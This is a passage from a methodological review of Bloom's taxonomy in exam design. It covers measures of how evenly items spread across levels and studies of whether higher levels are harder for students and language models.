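A level with no items adds nothing to the sum. The result is 1 if the items are spread evenly across the levels and 0 if they are all at one level. For the 200-item exam, the sum is 1.67, and dividing it by ln 6 (1.79) gives 0.93, even though the exam has six times as many remember items as create items. Entropy falls slowly at first as an exam becomes uneven, so a value above 0.9 is weak evidence of balance.

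The distance from the target is easier to interpret. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between the actual and target shares at each level. With even shares as the target, the differences are 13.3, 3.3, 3.3, 1.7, 6.7 and 11.7 percentage points. They add up to 40, so the distance is 0.20. A fifth of the items, or 40 out of 200, would have to move to another level to meet the target. The sum is halved because each misplaced item counts twice, as a surplus at one level and a shortage at another.

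Webb's balance index comes from the education researcher Norman Webb's work on matching tests to curriculum standards. Applied to Bloom levels, it is 1 minus half the summed differences from even shares, or 0.80 for the example. It resembles the previous measure reversed, except that it counts only levels with at least one item. An exam with half its items at remember and half at understand therefore gets a perfect 1.00. Anyone who reports the index should also give the number of levels covered.

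The next table compares four exams. The reversed exam has the shares of the 200-item exam in the opposite order, with 5% remember and 30% create. The spokes are in Bloom's order, and the areas are relative to the area of the polygon for even shares.

| Exam | Relative area | Normalised entropy | Webb's index | Distance from even shares | Distance from baking-course target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
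| Even shares | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| 200-item exam | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Reversed exam | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Half remember, half understand | 1.50 | 0.39 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.55 |

Only the last column, the distance from the target, differs between the 200-item exam and its reverse. The other measures don't depend on which level has which share, so they can't detect an exam that tests creating when the course taught facts. If an exam maker prints only one number, it should be the distance from the target, and the caption should name the target. But the distance treats all levels as equally far apart. Remember items in place of understand items add as much distance as the same number in place of create items, so the exam maker should still report the six shares.

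### Presence is not measurement

A spoke that reaches 5% shows that the exam has some create items. It doesn't show that the exam can measure how well anyone creates. For a true accuracy near 50%, the margin of error from chance, at 95% confidence, is

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / number of items)

| Bloom level | Items | Margin of error for a score near 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Remember | 60 | ±13 points |
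| Understand | 40 | ±15 points |
| Apply | 40 | ±15 points |
| Analyse | 30 | ±18 points |
| Evaluate | 20 | ±22 points |
| Create | 10 | ±31 points |

The student who got 5 of the 10 create items right could plausibly have a true accuracy anywhere between 19% and 81%, so the mark for create could belong anywhere in that range on its spoke of the accuracy plot. The calculation treats the ten items as a random sample of all the create items the exam could have included. If they are all variations on one task, such as designing an experiment, they give even less information about creating in general.

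A margin of error of 10 points would require about 96 create items, so if create items make up 5% of the exam, it would need more than 1,900 items. An exam maker who wants a separate score for create has to raise its share, combine it with evaluate, or collect results from several exams. If the aim is only an overall grade, ten create items may be enough to give create its intended weight, and the maker should leave out the accuracy plot.

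Label errors distort rare levels most, so they make the ten items even less certain. A bar chart can show the margin of error as a line on each bar, but the connecting lines on a radar plot make all six points look equally reliable.

### Two published profiles

In large sets of generated questions, a few questions can't distort the profile, but the profile still depends on how the questions are labelled. *ScIRGen* contains 61,376 questions with answers, generated from descriptions of scientific datasets about the Tibetan Plateau and from related papers. Remember and understand together make up 40.3% of the questions, analyse 20.4% and create 9.8%, which leaves 29.5% for apply and evaluate.

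The generator worked through 18 question types from research on tutoring, such as definition, comparison and causal antecedent (why something happens). For datasets with related papers, the researchers requested three questions of each type. For the others, a model first chose the eight most suitable types. The generator did not target Bloom's levels, and a language model measured the spread over them afterwards.

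The labelling model was prompted to start from the question's main verb and choose the level of the dominant skill. It received only the question, not the source text. The paper does not name the model.

The labeller put 4,010 causal antecedent questions under analyse, about a third of that level's total, but this placement is debatable. One example asks why the Tibetan Plateau influences global climate. If the source gives the reason, answering means recalling or explaining it, and the prompt lists explaining under the understand level. Moving these questions to understand would cut the analyse share from 20.4% to about 14%.

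*ScIRGen* also reports a diversity index, defined as 1 minus the sum of the squared shares. The reported index is 0.91 for its own questions, and averages 0.62 and 0.38 for two existing collections of search benchmarks. But 0.91 is impossible with this formula, because the maximum for six levels, reached when the shares are even, is 1 − 6 × (1/6)², or 0.833. Based on the published shares, the true index must be between about 0.70 and 0.82, depending on how the combined shares divide. That is still above both averages, which supports the claim of a more even spread, but the margin is smaller than reported.

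An even spread may not be the right target for these questions, because the project's goal was to reflect what researchers really ask. Some of the labels for the benchmarks it criticises are also doubtful. For example, it describes DataFinder as dominated by the create level. The researcher who describes a research problem may be creating something, but the system only has to recommend a suitable dataset.

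*ScIRGen* also reports accuracy by level, and the accuracy plot has a different shape from the coverage plot. Ten of the eleven language models in its table have their highest accuracy at evaluate. GPT-4, for example, got 27% at evaluate and 10% at apply. The researchers suspect that ambiguity in scoring answers at the evaluate and create levels affected the results, so a long evaluate spoke on an accuracy plot may reflect the marking more than the models' ability.

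Shahgir, Lim and colleagues (2025) instead used the profile of expert-written questions as the standard in *ExpertGenQA*. They collected 147 questions and answers that experts had written for US railroad safety documents and compared them with questions from three generation methods. GPT-4o wrote the generated questions and also assigned all the Bloom levels.

About 39% of the questions from MDCure, which uses prompt templates without expert examples, were at the remember level. The experts' questions were spread more evenly across the levels. Prompts with a few expert examples came closer to the experts' profile. So did ExpertGenQA, which also sorts the examples by style (applying a policy, judging a scenario or clarifying a term) and asks for questions on one topic at a time. As with *ScIRGen*, the prompts did not request Bloom levels, so a generator can apparently reproduce much of a profile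 from examples.

The comparison would be stronger with a distance for each method, because "closer" otherwise depends on how the reader judges the figure. It also needs a margin of error. If the 147 expert questions are a sample of what such experts ask, a share of 20% is uncertain by about 6 points either way. The generated sets have between 3,658 and 8,030 questions, so nearly all the sampling error comes from the expert questions. GPT-4o's labels for its own questions also need an independent check.

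To test whether the questions were useful, Shahgir and colleagues also trained a small search model on each generated set and measured how often its top result was the right passage for an expert's question. Accuracy was 24% without this training, 28% with MDCure's questions, 31% with the example-based prompts and 37% with ExpertGenQA's. The methods with profiles closer to the experts' did better, but they also covered more of the documents' topics: 63% for MDCure, 73% for the example-based prompts and 94% for ExpertGenQA. The gain may therefore come from topic coverage rather than the Bloom levels, and a plot with six spokes for the levels cannot show which.

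## How difficulty varies by level for students

Higher Bloom levels are not reliably harder for students, so an exam maker may not be able to estimate an exam's difficulty from its coverage profile. Several studies of student exams find that recall items are easier than some higher-level ones. But items at the same level differ a lot in difficulty, and in one set of generated items the Bloom labels did not predict students' mistakes at all.

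### Tests of the hierarchy

If the levels form the cumulative hierarchy that Krathwohl describes, with each one building on the last, a student's score at each level should help predict their score at the next. For example, the "understand" score should help predict the "apply" score, and adding the "remember" score should not improve that prediction.

*A Causal Model Analysis of Bloom's Taxonomy* tested this by measuring the links between neighbouring levels and between levels further apart. When the researchers added general ability to their model, both kinds of link depended heavily on it. Students who do well at one level may therefore do well at the next because they are strong students overall, whether or not one level builds on the other.

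An example shows how the chain test works and why its result can be unclear. Nevid and McClelland (2013), in *Using Action Verbs as Learning Outcomes*, gave 144 students in two introductory psychology courses three multiple-choice exams, using items from the question bank that came with the textbook. They sorted the items into four types: identify, define or describe, apply, and evaluate or explain. Students' scores on define and apply items had a correlation of 0.75, and their scores on apply and evaluate items had a correlation of 0.83. In a perfect chain, the correlation between the two ends is the product of these links:

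0.75 × 0.83 = 0.62

The correlation between define and evaluate scores was 0.81, which is consistent with a chain but equally well explained by general ability. It is higher than the product of the define-apply and apply-evaluate correlations, but chance errors in the apply scores make that product too low. Dividing the product by the reliability of the apply scores, meaning the share of their variation that isn't chance error, corrects for this. The reliabilities of the four types ranged from 0.75 to 0.86, so the correlation expected from a chain is between 0.72 and 0.83, a range that includes the observed 0.81.

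*Probing Internal Assumptions of the Revised Bloom's Taxonomy* (Larsen, Endo and Yee, 2022) summarises the other early tests. A 1966 study found that synthesis and evaluation were in the wrong order, and the 2001 revision swapped them. Seddon's 1978 review and a 1981 analysis by Hill and McGaw suggested that knowledge, the lowest level, may not belong to the same structure as the other five. Hill and McGaw also found direct links between levels that aren't neighbours, such as comprehension and analysis. These findings led to the revision's separate knowledge dimension and looser hierarchy.

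*A General Approach for Testing for Correlated Errors in Longitudinal Data* supports part of the original taxonomy's order. It used a thinking-skills test from a gifted programme for grades 6 to 8 and found that analysis came before synthesis and evaluation.

A newer method estimates which levels each person has mastered. *Measuring cognitive levels in high-stakes testing* (2025) applied it to 1,000 applicants to English PhD programmes in Iran, who had answered 30 multiple-choice items on grammar, vocabulary and reading. The items covered only three levels: remember, understand and analyse. In a strict hierarchy, where mastering a level requires mastering those below it, only four of the eight combinations of mastered levels are possible.

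| Levels mastered | Share of applicants | Fits a strict hierarchy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38% | Yes |
| Remember only | 12% | Yes |
| Remember and understand | 7% | Yes |
| All three | 22% | Yes |
| Understand only | 3% | No |
| Analyse only | 2% | No |
| Remember and analyse | 1% | No |
| Understand and analyse | 14% | No |

The researchers conclude that the results support the hierarchy, and 80% of applicants fit it. But applicants who have mastered all the levels or none would fit any order. Only the other 39% can show which order is right, and just half of them fit Bloom's. The order "understand, analyse, remember" would fit almost as many of them, which agrees with the older suspicion that recall is separate from the other levels.

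The study's figures also conflict. It reports that 56% of applicants had mastered the remember level, 39% understand and 28% analyse, but adding up the combinations in the table gives 43%, 47% and 39%. By those totals, remember would no longer be the level mastered by the most applicants.

### A hard fact and an easy analysis

Even a perfect hierarchy would not make every analyse item harder than every remember item. Suppose a lecturer on baking mentions once that baker's yeast has 16 chromosomes, and 100 students later answer these two items:

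| Bloom level | Item | Students who get it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Remember | How many chromosomes does baker's yeast have? (a) 4 (b) 8 (c) 16 (d) 23. Answer: c | 70 |
| Analyse | A baker's neighbour uses a blue bowl and makes better bread. The baker concludes that blue bowls improve bread. What does the baker assume? (a) Blue bowls cost more. (b) The neighbour's recipe is no better. (c) The neighbour dislikes bread. (d) Nobody else owns a blue bowl. Answer: b | 5 |

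The remember item only requires students to retrieve a number, but most of them never learned it. The analyse item requires them to find the missing step in an argument, which is a more complex process, but the argument is short and the distractors are implausible.

Either item can become easier or harder without changing level. If the class recites the number of chromosomes the day before the exam, perhaps only 5 students will get the remember item wrong. A longer argument would make the analyse item harder, as would distractors that describe things the baker believes but doesn't need to assume.

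These results don't contradict the hierarchy, which predicts the order of difficulty only for items on the same material. An exam has items on many topics, and a student can see what is wrong with the argument about the bowl without knowing about chromosomes.

### Results from human-written exams

*Distractor Efficiency in an Item Pool for a Statistics Classroom Exam* (Testa, Toscano and Rosato, 2018) reports on 848 psychology students at the University of Turin, who each answered 30 items drawn at random from a pool of 174. Two of the researchers independently labelled the items as remember, understand or apply (kappa = 0.67) and settled disagreements by discussion.

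Students found the apply items hardest, getting 53% of them wrong, compared with 43% of the remember items and 40% of the understand items. But difficulty varied much more within each level than between levels, and level accounts for only about 8% of the variation. The standard deviation, a measure of the typical distance from the average, was 20 percentage points for remember items and 15 for apply items. If the values follow a bell curve, a random remember item would be harder than a random apply item about a third of the time.

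Part of that 8% may come from the topic. About 65% of the apply items were on inferential statistics (drawing conclusions about a population from a sample), compared with 18% of the understand items. If students find inferential statistics harder, apply items will look harder too.

Testa and colleagues mainly studied whether items at higher levels have better distractors. They counted a distractor as functional if at least 5% of students chose it and those students tended to have lower scores. On average, 77% of the distractors in an apply item were functional, compared with 65% in a remember item. A calculation gives students more ways to go wrong, such as confusing the standard deviation with the variance, and each mistake can be used as a distractor.

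The difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for difficulty and other features of the items. Too few students answer an easy item incorrectly for all its distractors to reach 5%. If 90% of students choose the correct answer, for example, at most two distractors can reach 5%.

*Analysis of the Difficulty and Discrimination Indices of Multiple-Choice Questions*, the largest of these studies by number of items, covers 905 items from the exams of 11 courses in a Turkish distance-learning degree in business administration. It also found that apply items were harder for students than remember and understand items, although some of the 20 students the researchers interviewed said the opposite. The lower-level items were better at separating strong students from weak ones.

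Nevid and McClelland found the clearest difference at the higher levels. Their psychology students got 47% of the evaluate or explain items wrong, compared with 40% of the apply items, 40% of the identify items and 36% of the define or describe items. The two researchers independently labelled half of the items and agreed on 90% of those. But they counted explaining as a higher-order skill, so their hardest group may have included many items at the understand level.

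The study of PhD applicants found the strongest link, with level accounting for 45% of the variation in difficulty. However, its labels were revised and selected using the applicants' answers, which can favour labels that match difficulty. Six experts labelled the items, and a program then suggested changes based on the answers. The researchers accepted a change if enough of the experts' labels supported it and it passed a statistical test. They then chose one of the six revised sets of labels according to how well it fitted the same answers.

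The order of the items may also have strengthened the link between level and difficulty. All seven analyse items were among the last ten, so some applicants may have got them wrong because they were tired or short of time. The study estimated the same effect on difficulty for understand and analyse, so its results suggest that remember items were easier than the rest, but not that analyse items were the hardest.

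Other studies had different results. Testa and colleagues cite a study of a drug therapy course in which analysis, synthesis and evaluation items were harder than the others. They also cite a 2011 study that found no relation between level and difficulty, and a 2013 study that found no strong relation.

Results for discrimination also vary. In Turin, it was almost the same at all three levels (0.35 or 0.36). In the psychology courses, it was highest for evaluate or explain items (0.33) and lowest for apply items (0.27). An exam maker therefore can't assume that adding higher-level items will make an exam better at separating students.

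### Why the studies disagree

The same level can involve different work in different subjects. Many apply items in the Turin exam required a calculation, and students could make a mistake at each step. In the psychology courses, students answered apply items by connecting a concept with an example, which may take only one step.

Teaching can also change which levels students find hard. In an example from Larsen and colleagues, an analysis item about a graph becomes a recall item if the teacher has already handed out the accepted analyses. Nevid and McClelland describe a series of pharmacy courses in which students got worse at recall items over time and better at analysis items, so a comparison of the two levels would depend on when in the series the students took the exam.

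Label errors shrink the measured differences in difficulty between levels, just as they shrink differences between coverage profiles. Labels based on verbs can also create a difference that isn't due to level, for example if a teacher uses "evaluate" mainly in questions with long texts.

Examiners often narrow the range of difficulty themselves. Nevid and McClelland cite a common rule that an item is too easy if more than 80% of students get it right and too hard if fewer than 20% do. An examiner who follows this rule will remove the simplest recall items and the hardest analysis items, and the remaining items may be about equally hard at every level. The Turkish and Turin studies also covered only the levels up to apply, so they provide no evidence about the top three.

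### When a model labels its own items

A language model can label each item with a Bloom level and a difficulty as it writes. In *Student Use of LLMs and the Limits of AI-Generated Question Difficulty*, An and Wang compared such labels with students' answers in two undergraduate courses, one on machine learning and one on big data and cloud computing. Two models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3.1-flash-lite, took turns writing multiple-choice items from the lecture content. In each set of six, the model labeled two items easy, two medium and two hard.

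The models generated 378 items, and the instructors used 311 of them in 52 short quizzes over a ten-week term. Every 15 to 20 minutes during a lecture, students had two or three minutes to answer three or four items. They did not see the difficulty labels. The 54 students gave 7,888 answers, or about 25 per item.

An and Wang measured the relationships with Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of items on two measures. The correlation is 1 if the order is the same on both, −1 if it is reversed, and around 0 if the two measures are unrelated.

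| Measures compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Model's difficulty label and model's Bloom level | 0.90 |
| Model's difficulty label and share of students who got the item wrong | 0.06 |
| Model's Bloom level and share of students who got the item wrong | 0.02 |
| Length of the answer options and share of students who got the item wrong | −0.18 |

The models mostly labeled recall items "easy" and analysis items "hard", much as FLAME's rules do. In the two courses, however, neither label predicted which items students would get wrong.

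Items labeled hard had longer stems and options, and their stems contained numbers more often. But students did slightly better on items with longer options, possibly because longer options contain more clues, although the correlation alone can't show this.

#### How much the easy items hide

The roughly 70% of items that everyone got right are tied for the lowest difficulty, which limits how high the correlation can be. If the three difficulty labels were equally common and every item that anyone got wrong were labeled "hard", the rank correlation would be about 0.79. The actual correlation of 0.06 is far lower, so the ties alone can't explain it.

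Tied items can still differ in difficulty. An item that 2% of such students would get wrong has a 60% chance of getting all 25 answers correct. An item that 6% would get wrong still has a 21% chance, so both could appear to have a difficulty of zero.

With 311 items, the correlation has a margin of error of about ±0.11, so the result is consistent with a weak correlation in these quizzes but not a strong one. The students had probably heard the relevant explanations only minutes earlier, and the same items might vary more in difficulty on a final exam. An and Wang acknowledge that the high scores limited the variation and that the data came from a single institution.

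The 0.02 also depends on the models' Bloom labels, which may not match the items' real levels. The study did not compare these labels with independent ones. If many of the "analyse" items only tested recall, the labels would not predict difficulty even if real analysis items were harder. A stronger test would use human labels and a group of students who get more of the items wrong.

An and Wang recommend estimating difficulty from students' answers instead of the model's labels. This requires enough students and enough wrong answers. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Q&A Test*, Wróblewska, Grabek and colleagues (2025) gave 45 students a 22-item test that GPT-4o had written for a course on language processing. All the students gave the same answer to five items, so the researchers had to leave those out of their item response model. The difficulty estimates for the other 17 ranged from −45 to 9,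 on a scale where most people's ability lies between −3 and 3. Such extreme values show that the answers contained too little information to place some items on the scale.

### Generated exams compared with expert items

Generated items aren't always as easy as those in the data science quizzes. Isley, Gilbert and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Quality of AI-Generated Exams*, studied 1,686 students in 91 classes at US colleges. For 71 of the classes, OpenAI's o3-mini wrote a separate exam for each course, using the syllabus and earlier homework or exams. Students in the other 20 classes, all in statistics, answered expert-written items from a 2012 practice exam for AP Statistics, a college-level course for high school students.

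The researchers prompted the model for items that required several steps of reasoning or combined concepts. The model wrote and judged one item at a time, and the next prompt included examples of accepted and rejected items. Once 20 items had passed, the model checked them again and chose the ten it rated hardest. The researchers added this last step because the items had seemed rather easy.

All the students took the same quantitative reasoning test at the start of the term. Isley and colleagues used it to place both groups on one ability scale, with an average of about 0, and fitted an item response model without a guessing parameter.

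| | Generated items | AP Statistics items |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 60% | 39% |
| Average difficulty parameter | −0.45 | 0.35 |
| Average discrimination parameter | 1.3 | 1.2 |

With these averages, a student of average ability would have a 64% chance of answering a typical generated item correctly and a 40% chance with a typical AP item. The generated items were clearly easier, even though the model had selected the ones it rated hardest. The difference in discrimination was small enough to be due to chance.

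The researchers did not assign the two kinds of exam at random, which limits the comparison. The AP items went only to statistics classes, while the generated exams covered subjects such as computer science and chemistry. The common scale also relies on students' ability staying the same during the term. If one group learned more than the other, its exam would look easier than it was. A language model chose the AP questions for each class and tended to pick difficult ones, so the gap may not apply to expert-written items in general.

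Isley and colleagues do not break the results down by Bloom level. The generated items may have been easier because more of them tested recall, or because the model wrote easier items at every level. To find out, someone would have to label the items in both sets by Bloom level without knowing their source, then compare difficulty within each level.

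## How difficulty varies by level for language models

A higher Bloom level does not reliably make a question harder for language models either. In one benchmark on teaching, most models did best on items at the analyse level, the highest it covers. In another study, some models' accuracy collapsed when the tasks moved up to the create level. In both studies, other things changed along with the level.

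### One scenario, four questions

Chen and colleagues built BloomQA to test models on practical advice in fields without a large bank of exam questions. They started from expert guidelines: a book on teaching, the US dietary guidelines and a guide to stroke recovery. A language model extracted recommended practices from each text, and experts checked them. After further filtering, 36 practices remained for teaching, 55 for diet and 52 for caregiving.

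GPT-4o-mini then wrote short scenarios in which someone breaks one of these practices, without naming the practice. In one, Dr Lisa asks her 155 politics students to predict the outcome of current events. She can't keep track of all the predictions, and some students have forgotten theirs by the time she discusses them. She breaks the practice of returning to students' predictions promptly and discussing how accurate they were. Experts reviewed 50 scenarios from each field and found 96% acceptable.

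Each scenario became four items, one for each level from remember to analyse. The correct practice is the same in all four, and so are the distractors, which are other practices drawn at random from the same field. Only the question and the wording of the options change:

| Bloom level | Question | Correct option for Dr Lisa, shortened |
|---|---|---|
| Remember | Which practice does the scenario violate? | Get the most out of students' predictions |
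| Understand | Which practice explains why the problem occurred? | If predictions aren't used well, students may miss insights |
| Apply | Which practice would solve the problem next time? | Discuss students' predictions in class |
| Analyse | Which practice fits best compared to the others? | Using predictions engages students (pro), but may not work if the timing is poor (con) |

Keeping the practice fixed avoids a problem in the studies of students, where items at different levels often covered different topics.

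Eight models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2, each answered 2,400 items per field, based on 600 scenarios. They had to reply with only the letter of their choice. The table gives their average accuracy. Guessing would give 25% in diet, where the items have four options, and 20% in the other two fields, where they have five.

| Field | Remember | Understand | Apply | Analyse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
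| Teaching | 62% | 56% | 49% | 74% |
| Diet | 67% | 56% | 62% | 58% |
| Caregiving | 67% | 73% | 72% | 81% |

In teaching, GPT-4o got 88% of the analyse items right but only 48% of the apply items. Five other models also did clearly best on the analyse items. Llama 3.3 did best on the remember items, and Mixtral scored about 20% at every level, no better than guessing.

Eight models are too few to fit an item response model, so Chen and colleagues used a mixed-effects model. It splits the chance of a correct answer into separate contributions from the language model, the Bloom level and the practice:

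log odds of a correct answer = baseline + model + level + practice

The odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. The practice term accounts for some practices being harder to recognise than others, so that a few hard ones don't distort the comparison between levels.

In teaching, the odds of a correct answer were a quarter as high on apply items as on analyse items. A model with an 80% chance of getting an analyse item right (odds of 4 to 1) would have a 50% chance at apply (1 to 1), 58% at understand and 66% at remember. In diet, the odds were about 1.5 times as high at remember as at analyse, and 1.3 times as high at apply, while understand and analyse did not reliably differ. In caregiving, analyse was the easiest level, as in teaching, and remember was the hardest.

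### What the four items really test

Chen and colleagues conclude that models sometimes do relatively well at higher-order reasoning but fail more often on lower-level items. This conclusion assumes that each item tests the level it is labeled with, and the Dr Lisa items give reasons to doubt that.

The scenario never states which practice Dr Lisa broke, so the test taker has to work it out from what happened. All four items require this diagnosis, which is closer to understanding or analysis than to memory, so even the remember item does not test recall.

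The apply item may have more than one good answer. It asks what would help next time, and the answer key accepts only the practice that Dr Lisa broke. But one distractor is to use online discussion boards, which seems a sensible way to handle predictions from 155 students. If many apply items have this flaw, it could partly explain the low scores at that level.

The analyse item, by contrast, contains an extra clue. Its options list pros and cons, and the correct option's drawback is that it may not work if the timing is poor, which is Dr Lisa's problem. The other three versions of the option don't mention timing. The longer options also give a model more words to match against the scenario.

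Wording often differs between levels in other question sets too. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing using Bloom's Taxonomy* (2026) reports that a simple program that weighs only how distinctive each word is identified a question's level 73% of the time, compared with 17% expected by chance. A language model's accuracy may therefore differ between two levels because of their wording.

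However, the pros and cons in the options can't explain all the differences in accuracy. In diet, the analyse options also had to compare benefits and limitations, but models found those items no easier than the understand ones. Pairing each of the four questions with each of the four sets of options could separate the effect of the question from that of the options. If the analyse options raised accuracy even with the remember question, the wording of the options would be responsible. Running the items without the scenarios would also show how much the options reveal about the correct answer.

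The answer format can also create differences between levels. In Chen and colleagues' tests of smaller models, Llama 3.1 8B got 32% of the diet items right at the remember level but only 4.5% at the understand level. Guessing would give 25%, so a lack of knowledge alone can't explain the lower score. The model may often have failed to reply with a usable letter.

### Whether success carries over between levels

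Chen and colleagues also found that models that succeeded at a lower level succeeded at higher levels between 87% and 100% of the time, while those that failed at one level succeeded at other levels between 0% and 34% of the time.

The published range of rates must come from a coarser comparison than single teaching items, such as whole practices or all three fields together. The eight models averaged 62% at the remember level and 49% at the apply level. Even if every item answered correctly at apply was also answered correctly at remember, only 78% of the items answered correctly at remember could also be correct at apply.

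The design also makes a strong link between the levels likely. The four items share a scenario, a correct practice and a set of distractors, so a model that recognises Dr Lisa's mistake has a good chance of getting all four right, even if no level builds on another. Similarly, general ability can link students' scores at different levels.

If the levels form a hierarchy, test takers who succeed at a higher level should rarely fail at a lower one, but should often succeed at a lower level and fail at a higher one. Chen and colleagues report that success at a higher level predicted success at a lower one better than the reverse. They describe this as consistent with human learners, although the models did not follow the hierarchy step by step.

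But this kind of asymmetry appears whenever one level is harder, for whatever reason. Suppose a model gets the remember item right in 60 of 100 scenarios, the apply item in 50, and both in 45. Then 90% of its apply successes come with a remember success (45 of 50), but only 75% of its remember successes come with an apply success (45 of 60). The percentages would be the same if the apply items were harder because of ambiguous answer keys. Analyse had the highest average accuracy on single teaching items, so the asymmetry between analyse and the lower levels must run against Bloom's order for those items.

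### Rewriting questions at a higher level

By contrast, Khoramfar, Ramezani and colleagues (2025) report in *DeepQuestion* that accuracy fell by up to 70% as tasks moved up Bloom's levels. They took 60 maths problems from GSM8K and 60 Persian-language physics questions from Iran's university entrance exam, and made two new versions of each.

The first version targets the apply level by hiding the question in a story with irrelevant details and numbers. For example, a question about an object's position over time becomes a story about an environmental drone that includes information about the weather. The second version targets the evaluate and create levels by reversing the task. If the original question has the solution x = 5t + t², the model has to write a physics question with that solution.

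Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote the questions. It first drafted a prompt for converting them, then scored the draft from 0 to 10 and revised it until the score was high enough. An expert approved the prompts, and the researchers reviewed the new questions by hand. The table gives the accuracy of three of the ten models they tested.

| Model | Maths: original | Maths: story | Maths: write a question | Physics: original | Physics: story | Physics: write a question |
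|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 97% | 97% | 25% | 48% | 45% | 18% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98% | 100% | 37% | 77% | 72% | 27% |
| o4-mini | 100% | 100% | 97% | 83% | 77% | 80% |

The stories made little difference to these models. GPT-4.1's five-point drop in physics amounts to three of the set's 60 questions. The stories are longer than the originals, but the answers and grading are the same, so the comparison is fairly well controlled. However, it may not compare different levels. GSM8K already consists of word problems, which Huber and Niklaus's annotators placed at the Apply level, so the stories mainly test whether a model can ignore irrelevant details.

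The large drops come from the writing task, where the format and the grading changed along with the level. For the original questions, a model had to produce a known answer. For the writing task, a model had to write a question, and Khoramfar and colleagues checked whether o4-mini and the model itself could solve it correctly. A model could therefore lose credit for a sound question that it couldn't solve. The check may also have favoured o4-mini, whose questions no other model checked.

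A simpler writing task would help separate these effects. For example, a model could write a one-step addition problem with the answer 12. This task uses the same format and grading but takes little creativity. If Llama 3.3 did badly at that too, the drop would be weak evidence about the difficulty of the create level.

Khoramfar and colleagues ruled out language as the explanation by translating the maths questions into Persian and the physics questions into English. Llama 3.3 and GPT-4.1 still did far worse at writing questions than at solving them. Translation didn't change the format or the grading, so either of those, rather than the Bloom level, could still explain the drop.

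The size of the drop also depends heavily on the kind of model. Llama 3.3 and GPT-4.1 are general-purpose models, while reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering. One reasoning model, o4-mini, lost only about 3 points on each subject, but another, DeepSeek-R1, lost 30 in maths and 10 in physics. Khoramfar and colleagues conclude that neither kind of model performs strongly at the create level, but o4-mini's scores of 97% and 80% contradict this, at least for writing questions that have the required answer.

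The evidence is less encouraging on the quality of the new questions, which can be poor even when their answers are correct. When o4-mini compared them with the originals, it judged that the original physics questions demanded more reasoning in more than half the comparisons, even when o4-mini had written the new questions itself.

### From GPT-4 to newer models

Studies of older models often found that performance declined slightly from lower to higher levels. In *Could ChatGPT get an Engineering Degree?*, GPT-4 scored slightly lower on university exam questions at apply and analyse than at the levels below. Nearly all of the 207 labelled questions were at the lowest four levels, and the two experts who labelled them agreed on only about half the labels. *ChatGPT-4’s Level of Dermatological Knowledge Based on Board Examination Review Questions* reports 82% accuracy at remember and a downward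 trend at higher levels that narrowly missed statistical significance.

The gap was small in a larger set of medical questions. *A multi-model longitudinal assessment of ChatGPT performance on medical residency examinations* compares results on 500 lower-order questions and 541 higher-order ones. In 2023, GPT-4 got 83% of the lower-order questions and 79% of the higher-order ones right. In 2024, GPT-4o got 87% and 85% right. Both gaps are small enough to be due to chance.

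*Evaluating the Accuracy and Educational Potential of Generative AI Models* found a steeper decline on pharmacy questions. Across ChatGPT 3.5, ChatGPT 4o and Gemini 2.5, 87% of answers were correct at remember, 83% at understand, 74% at apply and 66% at analyse. However, graders marked 14% of the analyse answers as partially correct and none of the apply answers. A larger share of answers was wrong at apply (26%) than at analyse (20%), so which level was hardest depends on how partially correct answers are counted.

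In *Bloom’s taxonomy-based comparison of artificial intelligence and dental students in restorative dentistry*, Akkurt, Yılmaz and Akgül (2026) gave newer chatbots and 236 students the same 89 multiple-choice items from Turkey's specialist entrance exam. Each student answered the items once, and each chatbot did so nine times over three days.

| Bloom level | Items | ChatGPT 5 | Copilot | Gemini 3 | Students |
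|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remember | 24 | 94% | 97% | 97% | 82% |
| Understand | 52 | 82% | 92% | 92% | 81% |
| Apply | 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 87% |
| Analyse | 11 | 97% | 97% | 83% | 87% |

Difficulty did not follow Bloom's order for either the students or the chatbots. ChatGPT 5, Copilot and the students all did worst on understand items, while Gemini 3 did worst on analyse items. But there were only 2 apply items and 11 analyse items, and repeating them nine times only shows how consistent a chatbot is. Gemini 3 gave 17 wrong answers on analyse items, about as many as if it had failed the same two items every time. The exam questions were also public, so the chatbots may have been trained on them or found them through a web search.

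Other recent results don't agree on the hardest level either. *STEMVerse* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to label 20,374 science and maths problems from existing benchmarks by Bloom level. The small open Qwen and Llama models it tested did best at understand, not remember. In maths, the accuracy of one version of Qwen2.5-7B fell from 54% at apply to 34% at analyse. However, the maths problems range from school exercises to olympiad questions, so the analyse items may be harder because more of them come from competitions.

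*Almieyar-Oryx-BloomBench* (Abootorabi, Ghahroodi and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on questions about images, models did well at the understand level but struggled at remember and create. The remember items include recognising logos, traffic signs and textures, so a model can fail them by misreading the picture. The create items are multiple choice, such as picking the best ending for a poem, which Scully would not count as creating.

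All the models in these studies, including ChatGPT 5 and Gemini 3, are now weaker than the best current models. The BloomQA results and the largest drops in *DeepQuestion* come from models that were already well behind in 2026. Exam makers should therefore not assume that the same levels will be hard for a current model. If a model answers almost every question correctly, its scores also can't differ much between levels, as with the students who got full marks on easy quiz items.

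### Why models and people may find different levels hard

Remember items that are hard for people can be easy for a language model, and vice versa. People forget facts that they have seen only once or twice, while the same facts may appear thousands of times in a language model's training data. The number of chromosomes in baker's yeast is hard for a class that heard it once in a lecture, but probably easy for a model. A detail from a company's internal manual could be easy for staff who use it every day, but hard for a model without access to the manual.

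Prior exposure can let a model, like a student, answer a higher-level item from memory. Exam makers usually know what a class has covered, but they rarely know exactly what a model's training data contained.

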